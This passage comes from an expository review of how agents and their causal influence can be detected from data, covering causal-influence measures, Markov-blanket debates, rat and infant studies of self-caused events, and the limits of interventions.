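Here A is the action and S′ is the next state of one particular object. The effect condition that Hafez and colleagues proposed averages this quantity over all situations, which can hide the situations in which the agent has control. For the thermostat that makes mistakes, C is about 0.47 bits on a mild day, because the temperature reveals the heater's setting and the setting varies a little.

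This figure depends on how often the system takes each action, but Seitzer and colleagues prove that data from the system's usual behavior can still show whether it has control, provided the state includes all the common causes. If C is above zero in some situation, the system must sometimes take at least two actions there that lead to different outcomes. Any other policy with full support would also sometimes take both actions, and what follows an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it. C would therefore be above zero under all such policies, so the system has control.

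As with information flow, a zero is less conclusive, because an action the system never takes in that situation might have a different result. We can rule out control only if the data have full support.

Seitzer and colleagues calculate C as though the system chose uniformly at random among its possible actions, so that the figure doesn't depend on the system's habits. This would raise the thermostat's score on mild days to one bit. For a robot, they train a neural network on the records to predict where the object will be next, given the present state and the action. Then, for any situation, they draw 64 random actions, predict the result of each, and measure how far each prediction is from the average. These interventions are only simulated, and if the records contain no similar actions, the network's predictions are only guesses.

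The method was tested in two simulations. In one, an agent slides an object along a line by colliding with it, and in the other, a robot arm picks up an object. The table shows how often each method gave a higher score to a randomly chosen situation where the agent had control than to one where it did not. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Sliding object | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Seitzer and colleagues' measure | 1.00 | 0.97 |
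| Uncertainty about the object's next state | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Whether the agent touches the object | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Attention weights in a neural network | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Touch is a worse indicator of control partly because an arm can be close enough to move an object without touching it. Even if the arm then moves away, it still counts as in control, because another action would have affected the object. So the measure shows when the system can affect the object, but not which of its actions moved it.

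These results are impressive, but for the robot arm, the correct answers came from a rule of thumb about how far the arm can move in one step. When the arm moved at random, it could influence the object in only 3.3% of the recorded steps, and finding those steps was much harder. The method also missed some moments when the arm hovered near the object.

Seitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they assume full knowledge of the state, which removes the problem of hidden common causes. When they tested an object on a rotating table, they had to add the table's angle and movements to the recorded state. If an arm's controller detected the table's rotation but the recorded state omitted it, the arm might seem to move objects that it was only following. They also assume that somebody has already divided the world into suitable variables. They found that neural networks sometimes fail to learn how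 actions affect objects.

Another limit is that the method needs to be given the column that records actions, so it does not protect anyone with an unlabelled table from the schedule trap.

### What later work has done with it

In *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024) applied the measure to a fixed set of recordings of a robot arm in a kitchen. The recordings showed only a few sequences of tasks, which created coincidences such as the light being on only when the microwave was open. A program trained on the recordings could easily learn to rely on these coincidences.

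To prevent this, Armengol Urpí and colleagues calculated which objects the arm could influence at each moment, and swapped the states of the other objects between recordings. This produced combinations that had never occurred, most of them physically possible. In unfamiliar arrangements of the kitchen, the trained robot succeeded 81% of the time with the kettle and 75% with the microwave. Without the extra examples, it succeeded 7% of the time with the kettle and 1% with the microwave.

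This is good indirect evidence that the measure can work on passive data, because frequent errors about what the arm could influence would have produced impossible examples. But the method assumes there are no unobserved variables and that objects rarely affect each other directly. The robot also almost never succeeded with the light switch or the hinged cabinet, perhaps because the recordings didn't show how to reach them from the starting position.

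Other researchers have used the measure while gathering new data. In *CAIMAN*, Yuan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) rewarded legged robots for gaining influence over objects, which helped the robots learn to push them, first in simulation and then in the real world. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same definition, including full support, to one agent's influence on another.

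*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates empowerment over long stretches of time, using only single steps recorded from an unknown policy. The program creates 50 "skills", each a different way of behaving. It works out where each skill would lead by joining recorded steps, even if nobody ever followed the whole route, and adjusts the skills to lead to futures that are as different as possible. The empowerment estimate is how much information a future state would give about which skill the agent was using.

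For a simulated ant with a ball, the estimate was highest when the ant was next to the ball and fell sharply when the ant kicked it away. In a maze, it was highest at junctions and lower in dead ends. It also collapsed at the entrances to teleporters that sent the agent somewhere at random. These patterns make sense, but they are the only check on the estimates, because calculating the true values was impractical. The method also discourages skills from straying far from the recorded actions, since the data contain little information about other actions.

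### Finding agents without labels

All of these methods start with a labelled action column. Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* tries to do without one. The program takes a table of numbers and goes through five steps:

1. Discard variables that hardly change.
2. Group the remaining variables into clusters, so that variables with high mutual information end up together.
3. Test whether each cluster has an approximate Markov blanket.
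4. If the test fails, try again with fewer clusters.
5. Label the variables in each cluster as sensors, actions or internal states, and treat everything else as external.

The third step needs some explanation. Call a cluster's internal variables I, its sensors S, its actions A, and everything outside it E. If S and A really stand between the inside and the outside, then once we know the present values of I, S and A, the next internal state should carry no further information about the next external state. Real boundaries always leak a little, so the program allows a small amount of leftover information, ε:

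$$I(I_{t+1}; E_{t+1} \mid I_t, S_t, A_t) \le \varepsilon$$

The I outside the brackets stands for mutual information, as before. Zarncke tried the program on simulated data from a few simple controllers in a shared environment and reported several failures.

When agents interacted or shared resources, the program quickly merged them into one. Zarncke points out that this follows from a strict definition of a blanket, since such agents are not independent. It is still a serious limitation, because many agents we might want to find spend much of their time interacting.

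The program also merges agents that do exactly the same thing. Solar panels in different places all respond to the sun in the same way, so the program classifies them as a single agent. Zarncke came to think this made sense, and it does as a description of the data. But if someone shaded one panel, only that panel would respond, so the panels have separate handles even though they can't be told apart in the records.

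Variables that seldom change are likely to get the wrong label unless the record is very long. An emergency brake, for instance, is an important handle that might never move during the recording. Zarncke rewrote the simulated controllers to avoid such variables, which isn't possible with real data.

Hidden common causes could also put the boundaries in the wrong place. Zarncke is mainly concerned about systems such as large language models, which can run on several computers and depend on human operators. Changes during the recording could also cause errors, and the computation needed grows very quickly with the number of variables. Zarncke accepts that the method can't yet find agents in real-world data.

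The program would probably fail at the start on the perfect thermostat. Its first step would discard the room's temperature, the one variable the thermostat controls, because the temperature never changes. Its second step would group the heater with the heat loss, since they share a full bit of information, and the resulting cluster would not include the temperature.

People learn to find agents in complicated data fairly well, but this is weak evidence that watching is enough, because people also intervene. Zarncke argues from this human success that the problem must be solvable, and also notes that we check whether something is an agent by prodding it to see if it evades us. Zarncke adds that intervening on the simulation would reveal its causal structure, as in the work of Kenton and colleagues.

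### Are Markov blankets real boundaries?

Zarncke's test assumes that a Markov blanket is a good sign of where an agent ends. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues question this assumption in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Judea Pearl introduced the blanket as a property of a variable in a causal graph, consisting of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others later treated blankets as physical boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this mistakes a feature of a model for a feature of the world, and that the usefulness of Pearl's blankets doesn't show that such physical boundaries exist.

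One of Friston's illustrations was a simulated "primordial soup" of particles. He took the eight most densely connected nodes as the inside and traced their blanket, which formed a ring resembling a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that a ring is unsurprising when the particles only affect their neighbours. The analysis also counted electrochemical influences but ignored mechanical ones, without giving a reason. Most importantly, someone had to choose the inside before the analysis could identify a blanket.

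The knee-jerk reflex is their most useful example for a search for handles. Neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick, and they can fire either because a doctor taps the knee with a hammer or because the patient's brain sends a command. Suppose we take the brain's command as the inside. Its blanket includes the neurons, because they are its direct effect, and the hammer, because it is another cause of that effect. If the neurons fire without a hammer tap, the brain must have sent a command, so we can learn something about the command from the hammer that we can't learn from the neurons alone.

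The doctor's hammer therefore becomes part of the patient's boundary. In Friston's simulation, such additional causes counted as active variables, which would make the hammer one of the patient's actions. An experiment would correct the mistake, because changing the patient's command doesn't move the hammer.

A more detailed model, with the tendon and the sensory nerve between the hammer and the neurons, would have a different blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that a blanket's location depends partly on the modeller's choices. They object less to the philosopher Andy Clark's view that a blanket in a model indicates some boundary in the world that is responsible for it. That seems a reasonable way to use Zarncke's results, though the boundary might belong to something other than an agent. A theory of agents also needn't give every agent a single boundary, since a scientist may have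 good reasons to draw different ones for different purposes.

Agents that move raise another difficulty. Demski (2023), in *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat about a causal graph with a variable for each place at each moment. We can draw a Markov blanket around a rock that never moves, because it always occupies the same variables. But a mouse might go left or right depending on where it smells cheese, so the left-hand square at noon is inside the mouse on some days and outside it on others. No fixed set of places and times contains all of the mouse and nothing else. We could instead give the mouse its own variable at each moment, wherever it is, but to define that variable we would already need to have found the mouse.

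John Wentworth replied that this idea of a blanket is too narrow, because a blanket could be any quantity that makes two parts of the world independent, even if it doesn't correspond to fixed places in a graph. Demski suggested the temperature of an agent's skin as an example, since we can define it without knowing in advance where the skin will be. Demski accepted that the original argument had assumed too much, and Wentworth agreed that the simplest version of the idea leaves out where the agent is.

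However, Demski worries that under the wider definition, a blanket without a causal graph may lose its causal properties, including the distinction between inputs and outputs. We need that distinction to find handles, because it tells us which parts of the boundary the agent sets and which parts the world sets. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests detecting blankets through causal discovery, which could restore the distinction, but the blanket would then be a product of causal discovery and couldn't replace it.

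### Signs of an agent in a familiar system

Passive data can reveal more if we already know how the environment behaves without an agent. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, give another heating example. In their model, the weather and the heater both affect a room's temperature, but neither affects the other. If nobody is controlling the heater, it should be on equally often in good and bad weather. Suppose the records show that the heater is on whenever the weather is bad and off whenever the weather is good. If we trust the model, this correlation suggests that somebody has been adjusting the heater to keep the room warm.

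Compagno and Zennaro represent this with two linked copies of the system. One shows what would happen without the agent, and the other shows what happens after the agent has acted. The same weather affects both copies, but we only observe the second. The agent sets the heater in the second copy according to the temperature in the first. Because the weather influences that temperature, the weather becomes correlated with the heater setting, although there is no direct arrow between them.

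One test of the idea used 10,000 simulated records. Good weather and a running heater each added one unit to the temperature, and each occurred at random half the time. A statistical test correctly found no relation between the weather and the heater. An agent was then added that turned the heater on if the room would otherwise be cold and off if not. The heater was now on in about half of the bad-weather records and none of the good-weather ones, and the test detected the relation.

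This agent is not very competent. In bad weather it turns off heaters that were already keeping the room warm, so the room is cold about a quarter of the time, exactly as often as before. This doesn't invalidate the test, because Compagno and Zennaro don't require agents to be rational, but it does mean the test detects a response to the temperature whether or not the response achieves anything.

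The theory assumes that the agent knows the causal structure of the system and acts quickly compared with changes in background conditions such as the weather. If it acted too slowly, the room might warm up by itself before the agent reached the heater.

A stronger assumption is that the observer has the right model of the system without the agent. Compagno and Zennaro recognise that an unexpected relation between weather and heater could instead mean that the model is wrong. The heater might contain an outdoor sensor that switches it on in bad weather, and the model would then need an arrow from the weather to the heater. The records fit both explanations, but we could test them by warming the room with a stove during bad weather. A heater with an outdoor sensor would stay on, while somebody who cared about the temperature would probably turn it off.

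The method needs no experiment on the agent, but it relies on causal knowledge about the agent's surroundings that may have come from earlier experiments. An engineer can give us this knowledge for a heating system, but if we had only an unlabelled table, we would have nothing to compare the records with.

An agent may be present even if the records contain no unexpected relation. An agent that sets the heater at random creates no link between the heater and the weather, though it might change how often the heater is on. An agent that always chooses the setting that would have occurred anyway leaves no trace. Compagno and Zennaro compare this to a person who lowers an arm exactly as fast as an anaesthetised arm would fall. Their proof also covers only a simple case, in which several variables affect the same outcome and the agent sets one of them.

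Even when we know there is an agent, its aim may be unclear. Smoking causes both pleasure and tar in the lungs, so a record of smokers' behavior and its effects will contain plenty of both. Compagno and Zennaro propose removing one effect at a time and letting the smoker respond. In their simulation, removing the tar didn't change how often the agent smoked, but removing the pleasure did. Their equations imply that removing the pleasure would reduce smoking from about 60% of cases to none. Like the experiments with the mouse and the cheese, this works because the agent can react to the change.

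They leave open whether passive data could sometimes reveal an aim as well, and their simulation suggests it could. Smoking adds 0.5 units of pleasure and 0.3 units of tar, but both also vary at random from case to case. The agent smokes only when pleasure would be high, so the cases with smoking have about 2.1 units more pleasure than those without, roughly four times what smoking causes. They have only 0.3 units more tar, which is exactly what smoking causes. Someone who already knew the size of both effects could therefore tell that the agent was after pleasure. But if every cigarette brought the same pleasure and the same tar, and neither varied otherwise, the data would not contain this clue, and only an experiment could show which of the two the agent was after.

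## How animals, infants and machines learn which changes are their own

An agent also has to work out which changes it caused. A baby who sees a hand go past has to find out whose hand it is, and a robot whose camera image shifts has to work out whether the camera or the room moved. Unlike someone who only reads its records, the agent can experiment, and it usually has access to its own commands.

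Does an agent need to treat its actions as interventions to learn which changes are its own, or are correlations enough? Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, give the example of a doorbell. A chime is normally good evidence that somebody is at the door, but not for a person who has just pressed the button. Someone who understands doorbells knows this at once. Someone who learns only from correlations might check the door the first few times, find nobody there, and learn that a chime doesn't predict a visitor when they have pressed the button themselves. With enough practice, the two people would behave in the same way.

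An experienced agent can often learn what its actions cause from correlations alone. If it accounts for everything that influences its choices and has tried each action in every relevant situation, the outcomes that follow an action reflect that action's effects. Correlations can mislead it when a hidden cause affects both its behaviour and the outcome. For example, a person who unknowingly drinks more coffee after sleeping badly may blame the coffee for slow work that the bad sleep caused.

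### Comparing predicted with actual sensation

The biologist Erich von Holst named the two kinds of sensation that an agent has to tell apart. *Reafference* is sensation caused by the agent's own action, and *exafference* is sensation with an outside cause. If you shake a branch, the feeling in your hand is reafference, but much the same feeling is exafference if you rest your hand on a branch that the wind is shaking.

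*Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) describes von Holst and Mittelstaedt's early experiments on flies. When a striped cylinder turns around a fly, the fly turns its body to compensate. When the fly turns by itself inside a still cylinder, its eyes receive nearly the same signal, but the reflex doesn't occur. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt then rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees, which swapped the positions of its eyes. When this fly moved by itself, it overcompensated and began to spin.

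The usual explanation is that the nervous system keeps a copy of each motor command and uses it to predict what the movement will feel like. It then subtracts the prediction from the actual sensation:

$$\text{outside change} = \text{sensed change} - \text{predicted effect of own action}$$

When a normal fly turns and the image shifts by v, the predicted shift is also v, so the difference between them is zero. If the fly's eyes are swapped, the same turn shifts the image by −v, but the prediction is still v. The difference is now −2v, and the fly reacts as if its surroundings had moved.

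This works only if the predictions are accurate, and it doesn't explain how the animal learned to make them. The animal never senses the effects of its own movements alone, because outside changes are always mixed in. Wilkins and Stathis illustrate the difficulty with a two-legged robot that learned to predict its sensations by walking on flat ground. The robot could later steady itself on slopes, but its predictions included the effects of gravity as though its own actions had caused them, so it would fall over on Mars, where gravity is weaker.

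Predictability alone does not show which changes an agent caused. An agent can predict the sunrise, which it does not cause, and may fail to predict where its own clumsy throw will land.

### Doing nothing as a baseline

Wilkins and Stathis propose that the agent should compare acting with doing nothing. Let x be what it observes now, X′ what it observes next, a an action, and ∅ the choice to do nothing. The effect of the action is

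$$\delta(a \mid x) = E[X'(a) \mid x] - E[X'(\varnothing) \mid x]$$

where E is the average over what might happen. Suppose a rowing boat drifts two metres downstream if the rower rests and moves five metres downstream if the rower pulls once. The rower is responsible for three metres and the current for two.

To estimate these quantities, Wilkins and Stathis train a neural network to predict the whole change, given the present observation and the action. They then run the network again with "do nothing" in place of the action, and subtract this prediction from the first. The training is ordinary prediction, and only the subtraction isolates the agent's effects. The agent must sometimes have rested in similar situations, or the "do nothing" prediction will be a guess. The method also assumes that the agent bases its decisions only on what it observes. Wilkins and Stathis accept that this may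 be unrealistic for animals, whose actions can depend on bodily states that they don't sense.

They tested it in three simulated worlds. In one, the agent pushed a cart with a pole balanced on it, and the network correctly attributed the effect of gravity to the world. In the video game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the network separated the changes around the chicken's body from the movement of the cars, though nobody had marked which pixels were the chicken. In the third world, the agent stood on a rotating platform and could turn its own view. When the agent and the platform turned in opposite directions, the image hardly changed, but the network still recovered two opposite movements. The platform's colour helped the network by showing which way the platform would turn next.

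Earlier researchers had objected that doing nothing also has effects, as when a goalkeeper stands still and lets in a goal. Wilkins and Stathis reply that these effects belong to the environment. This seems more a convention than a discovery, but it does little harm in a search for causal handles. In the heated room, either heater setting could count as "nothing", and the temperature difference between them would still be four degrees.

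Animals don't always distinguish the changes they cause from other changes in the way this formula would. If you press gently on your eye, the world seems to move even though you caused the change, but it seems to stay still when your eye muscles make a similar movement. In *Causal surgery under a Markov blanket*, Yon and Corlett (2022) suggest that people and other animals may represent the boundary between themselves and the world with something like a Markov blanket. If they do, the eye example shows that this representation can be wrong about what a person has caused.

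### Rats that made their own tone

To find out whether an animal distinguishes producing an event from seeing it, an observer should test the animal before it has practised producing the event, because practice can hide the difference. The animal first learns by watching that two events go together. It then gets its first chance to produce one of them, and the observer checks whether it expects the other.

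Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, did this with a light, a tone and sugar water. Over six days, each rat experienced 24 trials in which the light came before the tone, 24 in which the light came before the sugar water, and 24 in which a burst of noise came at the same time as the sugar water. (For some rats the tone and the noise swapped roles, and for some a series of clicks replaced the light.) The researchers hoped the rats would treat the light as a common cause of the tone and the sugar water, as low pressure is a common cause of the barometer reading and the storm.

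The researchers then added a lever to each chamber. For some rats, each press produced a ten-second tone. The press also played the tone to a partner in the next chamber, whose own lever did nothing, so both rats heard it equally often. The researchers counted how many times each rat poked its nose into the feeder during the tone. A rat that only hears the tone might infer that the light has occurred and that food is coming, but a rat that has just produced the tone itself has no reason to infer either.

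The experiment began with 32 rats. Blaisdell and colleagues excluded five that had not learned to check the feeder and lost the data from four others when equipment failed, which left 23. The results were:

| Comparison of nose pokes | Result | F(1, 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Made the tone or only heard it | Fewer when made | 5.12 (p < 0.05) |
| Made the noise or only heard it | No reliable difference | Below 1 |
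| Made the tone or made the noise | Fewer for the tone | 10.02 (p < 0.01) |

The crucial prediction is that making the sound should matter more for the tone than for the noise. The test of this prediction gave a borderline result of p = 0.05, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.

A second experiment, with 40 rats, compared this arrangement with a chain in which the tone came before the light and the light came before the food. In a chain, a tone the rat makes itself should still lead to food. As predicted, rats with common-cause training poked less if they had made the tone (p < 0.01), and rats with chain training showed no reliable difference. These results cover the period between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended, when food would be due in the chain.

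During the tone itself, however, making the tone affected nose pokes in a way that did not reliably depend on which training the rats had received. One would expect this if pressing the lever changed the rats' behaviour for some reason unrelated to causal reasoning.

### Simpler explanations

Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, proposed that rats that made the tone visited the feeder less because pressing the lever competed with going to the feeder. Blaisdell and colleagues had anticipated this explanation, pointing out that rats pressing for the noise still visited the feeder often, and that rats that made the tone pressed the lever about as often as those that only heard it (21 and 19 times on average). But when Dwyer and colleagues repeated the experiment, rats spent much more time at the lever during tones they had made. They also found fewer feeder visits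 in the control conditions, where Blaisdell and colleagues had found no difference.

Kutlu and Schmajuk (2012) offered an associative explanation. In their model, the rat forms an inhibitory link between pressing the lever and food, so it expects food less when it presses, without inferring what caused the tone.

Bowers and Timberlake repeated the main experiment with 20 rats, recording their behaviour continuously and analysing it in two-second periods. They also found that rats visited the feeder less when they made the tone themselves. But these rats had visited the feeder more than their partners in the ten seconds before the tone. Even rats whose lever was silent showed a peak of feeder visits before touching it, followed by a dip.

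Bowers and Timberlake suggest that this is a normal feeding sequence. A hungry rat searches the feeder, then grabs the lever as it might grab a cricket, and for a moment loses interest in the feeder. The rats that made the tone always heard it at that moment, while their partners heard it at varying moments. This explains the dip before and after the press much better than a general drop in expectation does. It is also a better explanation than simple competition, since rats that made the tone were on the far side of the chamber at least as often as their partners, and the lever can't have kept them there.

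They also raise a logical problem. The tone is evidence for the light only if the rat doesn't know whether the light came on. If the light is visibly off, neither rat should expect food because of the tone. The second experiment by Blaisdell and colleagues may partly escape this objection, because the researchers removed the bulb before testing.

The original result has held up better than its interpretation. Rats do respond differently to a tone they have made, but making the tone also changes what the rat is doing and how hungry it acts at that moment, so the intervention is not clean. In a related study, *Intervening to learn about effects of one's actions*, Bowers and Timberlake (2018) asked whether rats also *learn* differently about a signal they produce. They found a difference in general activity but not in the usual measures of responding for food, which made the result hard to interpret.

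Recognising an intervention after making one is easier than choosing one to get a result. In *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*, Torresan and Baltieri (2024) note that the rat study, even on the most generous reading, doesn't show that rats can choose interventions in this way. They compare it with work on capuchin monkeys, which are skilled tool users. Monkeys that had to push food out of a tube without dropping it into a trap often pushed from the wrong end, and the few that succeeded needed extensive trial and error. The successful monkeys had found a causal handle on the food, but they may have learned only that certain movements worked.

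### Babies and mobiles

Human babies also learn early what they can control. Rovee and Rovee (1969) tied a ribbon from each baby's foot to a mobile above the cot, so that kicking made the mobile move. Babies about ten weeks old soon kicked much more often. Babies who saw the mobile move independently of their kicks did not, so seeing the mobile move was not enough to cause the increase.

Some psychologists took this as evidence that the babies knew they were moving the mobile. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues (2018) tested that inference in *Can Infants' Sense of Agency Be Found in Their Behavior?* by building a simulated baby. It had no model of itself as a cause, and only became more likely to repeat a movement if something interesting happened afterward. It also moved more when its limb was connected to the mobile. The increase in kicking therefore shows that a baby is sensitive to the connection,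 but not that the baby represents it as causal.

A better test is to cut the ribbon, which, like the experiments with the mouse on ice, changes what an action does. A baby who expects kicking to move the mobile should be surprised when it no longer does, and might kick harder with that leg for a while. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues (2020) later looked for this burst of movement, together with a brain response to unexpected events, in babies aged three to four and a half months. Not all the babies showed the brain response, but those who did also had a stronger burst of movement in the relevant limb. This suggests that the ability is only beginning to develop at that age.

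*Mechanistic Foundations of Goal-Directed Control* (Lago, 2026) cites evidence that infants can predict the results of their movements before they reliably use those predictions to choose what to do.

Lago also built a computer model of infant learning. The model moved a hidden two-jointed arm and had to identify which of two dots on a screen the arm controlled. It failed to settle on a dot when it could use only the last few moments of evidence, and it settled most cleanly when it could use 32 steps. Because the other dot stayed still during each trial and nothing outside the model moved either dot, a learner could find its own dot from correlations alone. The test would have been harder if both dots had moved at the same time, with one merely following the other.

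### When people see control that isn't there

Adults can make the opposite mistake and believe they have a causal handle when they have none. In *Illusion of Control* (1996), the psychologist Helena Matute exposed people to unpleasant noises that stopped regardless of what they did. People who tried to stop the noise responded at nearly every opportunity and came to believe they had some control. Those Matute had told to investigate whether they had control responded only about half the time, and were much better at noticing that they had none. Later work by Matute and colleagues found that people who act more often tend to overestimate their control more.

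Suppose the noise stops by itself on 80 of 100 occasions, and somebody presses a button on 95 of them:

| | Noise stops | Noise continues |
|---|---|---|
| Button pressed | 76 | 19 |
| Button not pressed | 4 | 1 |

The noise stops 80% of the time in both rows, so pressing the button is uncorrelated with the noise stopping. But the person has seen the noise stop after 76 presses and has only five occasions without a press to compare with. Such a small sample could mislead in either direction, so it can't by itself explain why people tend to overestimate their control. They probably also give too much weight to the 76 apparent successes.

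Someone who pressed every time would lack full support and have nothing to compare with at all.

### A network that predicts its own effects

Ye's small network, which adds its action to one channel of the signal it is predicting, allows a closer look at what a system needs in order to detect its own influence. Ye gave the network two predictors that were alike except that only one received the action. *Agency gain* is the error saved by knowing the action:

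$$\mathcal{A} = \text{Err}_{\text{world}} - \text{Err}_{\text{self}}$$

Err_world is the error of the predictor that doesn't receive the action, and Err_self is the error of the one that does. After training, giving the predictor the action reduced its error by 80.7%. The reduction was larger, 98.8%, at an earlier stage when a random generator chose the actions, so agency gain is closer to a measure of how much an action affects what happens next than of where the action came from.

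Agency gain isn't a safe measure of effect either. Ye acknowledges that it uses observational data, and under certain assumptions it approximates the same conditional mutual information that gave the wrong answer about the barking dog. A dog that knew when it was barking could predict the arrival of letters better than one that didn't, so it would have a positive agency gain over the post.

Ye therefore added a test that replaces the action with zero in the predictor's input, while the real action still affects the signal. In the trained network, this multiplied the error by about 17. The test intervenes on the predictor, not on the world. It shows that the predictor relies on the action, and the dog's predictor would rely on barking in the same way.

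When Ye trained the network's policy to increase agency gain directly, the policy settled on an almost constant action and the gain disappeared. A constant action can still affect the signal, but both predictors can learn to account for it, so receiving it as input gives no advantage.

Ye tested whether the network would keep a record of its own activity. Ye used an extra training signal to make the network's internal state show whether it was acting. Another network received the same training, but with statistically matched noise in place of its own actions. Ye then removed the extra signal, ran both networks for 5,000 more steps, and checked how often their internal states were still correct. Guessing would be correct half the time.

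| | With the training signal | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own actions | 95.3% | 94.9% |
| Matched noise | 91.9% | 53.9% |

Ye concludes that a self-representation lasts only while it helps the network to predict, but this explanation of the large difference is doubtful. Ye froze all the networks' parameters during those 5,000 steps, so neither network could learn or unlearn anything, and a representation's usefulness could not affect whether it lasted. If the noise affected the signal as it did in Ye's main experiment, information about the noise would also have been useful for prediction. Perhaps the network's own actions were easier to recognise because it computed them from its own internal state. Ye reports repeated runs only for a different experiment, so it is unclear how much these figures would vary between runs.

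Ye also tried to train the network to show whether it had acted recently, but it detected only 12.3% of the moments just after an action had stopped. The figure rose to 56.5% when Ye added an input that comes close to supplying the answer, a running average of the size of the network's recent actions. Agency gain was almost the same without this input (81.1%) as with it (80.7%). A system can therefore use its present action well in prediction without keeping a readable record that it has acted.

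### Detecting an effect and learning from it

Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, asked whether detecting one's own effects changes later behaviour. Han's agents could choose an action that was immediately comfortable but harmed them later. After they learned to avoid it, Han erased their memory of individual events to see whether the avoidance would last.

Two versions of the agent detected their own influence about equally well, with agency gains of 0.825 and 0.828, and both avoided the harm while they still had their memories. In one version, events the agent had caused could also change a slowly learned set of preferences. This version still avoided the harm in every case after its memories were gone, while the version without this slow learning never did.

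This comparison used ordinary simulated agents. In a separate test with spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as biological neurons do, the full agent still avoided the harm 92% of the time after Han erased its memories. The figure fell to zero when Han removed the part that linked learning to the agent's own influence.

These results confirm that detection alone doesn't produce lasting behaviour, but that was almost certain in advance, because an agent with no slow learning can't retain what it learned once its memories are gone. In the spiking test, the agent without the link seems to have learned nothing lasting about the risk, so its failure doesn't show that a different learning rule would also have failed.

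Han's test of learning eight tasks in a row is a fairer comparison, because the rival methods could learn. Han scored each event for whether it belonged to the agent, whether the agent had caused it and whether it mattered. One learner multiplied the three scores, so a zero on any of them prevented learning, while another averaged them. During each new task, misleading events that the agent had not caused interfered with the earlier tasks. At the end, the multiplying learner was right 88% of the time and the averaging learner about 25% of the time. Han designed the interference to come from outside, which favours a learner that ignores outside events. Still, the test shows why an agent might benefit from knowing which changes are its own, since it can then avoid learning lasting lessons from coincidences.

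### Is a model of one's own effects a sign of consciousness?

Ye and Han both say they make no claim about consciousness, but some researchers treat this kind of model as relevant to it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) lists properties that might indicate consciousness in an AI system, based mainly on scientific theories of consciousness in humans. One is *embodiment*, which a system has if it models how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and uses the model in perception or control. The system doesn't need a physical body. A later version, *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025), keeps this indicator.

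Butlin, Long and colleagues think a system with more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, though they don't regard any one indicator as proof. Their working assumption, which many philosophers reject, is that the right kind of computation would be enough for consciousness. Ye's network arguably meets part of the embodiment indicator, since it uses its action to predict its input, but the effect it has to model is only a fixed multiple of the action on one channel.

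Learning such a model is not proof of experience. Many speakerphones learn how sound from their own loudspeaker reaches their microphone, predict the echo, and subtract it so that callers don't hear themselves. They also have the mixture problem, because it is hard to learn the echo while somebody in the room is talking. Von Holst's flies seem to make much the same comparison, but the fact that a speakerphone makes it gives us almost no reason to think that the speakerphone feels anything.

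## When interventions mislead or cannot be made

An intervention rules out hidden common causes, but it can still give the wrong answer about a causal handle. Suppose a rat holds a lever down with its left paw. An experimenter restrains that paw to test whether it has any effect, and the rat switches to its right paw. The lever stays down, so the left paw seems to have no effect.

### Backups and cancelling effects

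Let A be 1 when the left paw presses, B be 1 when the right paw presses, and E be 1 when the lever is down. The rat uses its right paw only when its left paw isn't pressing, so

$$E = A \text{ or } B, \qquad B = \text{not } A$$

Whatever value the experimenter gives A, E is 1. The solution is to fix the backup too:

| What the experimenter does | Left paw | Right paw | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the left paw press | Pressing | Idle | Down |
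| Restrains the left paw | Idle | Pressing | Down |
| Restrains the right paw and makes the left paw press | Pressing | Idle | Down |
| Restrains both paws | Idle | Idle | Up |

If a coin flip decides whether the left paw presses the lever, the information flow from that paw to the lever is zero while the right paw is free and one bit while the right paw is kept off the lever. Holding the right paw down on the lever would hide the effect again, so the result depends on the position in which the experimenter fixes the backup paw.

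The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same procedure in genetics, where one group of genes may become active only when another fails. The geneticist first keeps the backup genes inactive and varies the main ones, then disables the main ones and varies the backup genes. This is harder when nobody knows which part is the backup. With 20 candidate action variables, there are 190 pairs to disable, and 1,140 groups of three if there might be a second backup.

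Strictly speaking, the rat's handle on the lever is whether it presses at all, with either paw. The left paw alone isn't a handle while the right paw is free to replace it. The switch from one paw to the other suggests that the rat is keeping the lever down, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm, but it doesn't prove that the rat has this goal, since genes can replace each other in the same way without having any goal.

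Two effects of a single action can also cancel. Opening a window might cool a room by 4 degrees while a thermostat responds with 4 degrees of extra heat, so the temperature doesn't change. The Encyclopedia distinguishes a *total* cause, which changes the outcome when everything else is free to respond, from a *direct* cause, which changes it when every other variable is held fixed. Opening the window is a direct cause of the temperature but not a total cause. An experimenter could find the effect by holding the heater's output constant, or by noticing that the heater was working harder.

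### Effects that appear only in combination

Many staircases have a light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom. Flipping either switch always changes the light. Now suppose an experimenter sets each switch by its own coin toss, but compares the light with only one switch at a time. The light is on half the time for either position of the upper switch, and the same is true of the lower one, so neither switch seems to matter. LuValle and colleagues write this with U₁ and U₂ for the switches, R for the light, and ⊕ for an operation that gives 1 when its two inputs differ:

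$$R = U_1 \oplus U_2$$

$$I(U_1;R) = I(U_2;R) = 0, \qquad I(U_1,U_2;R) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

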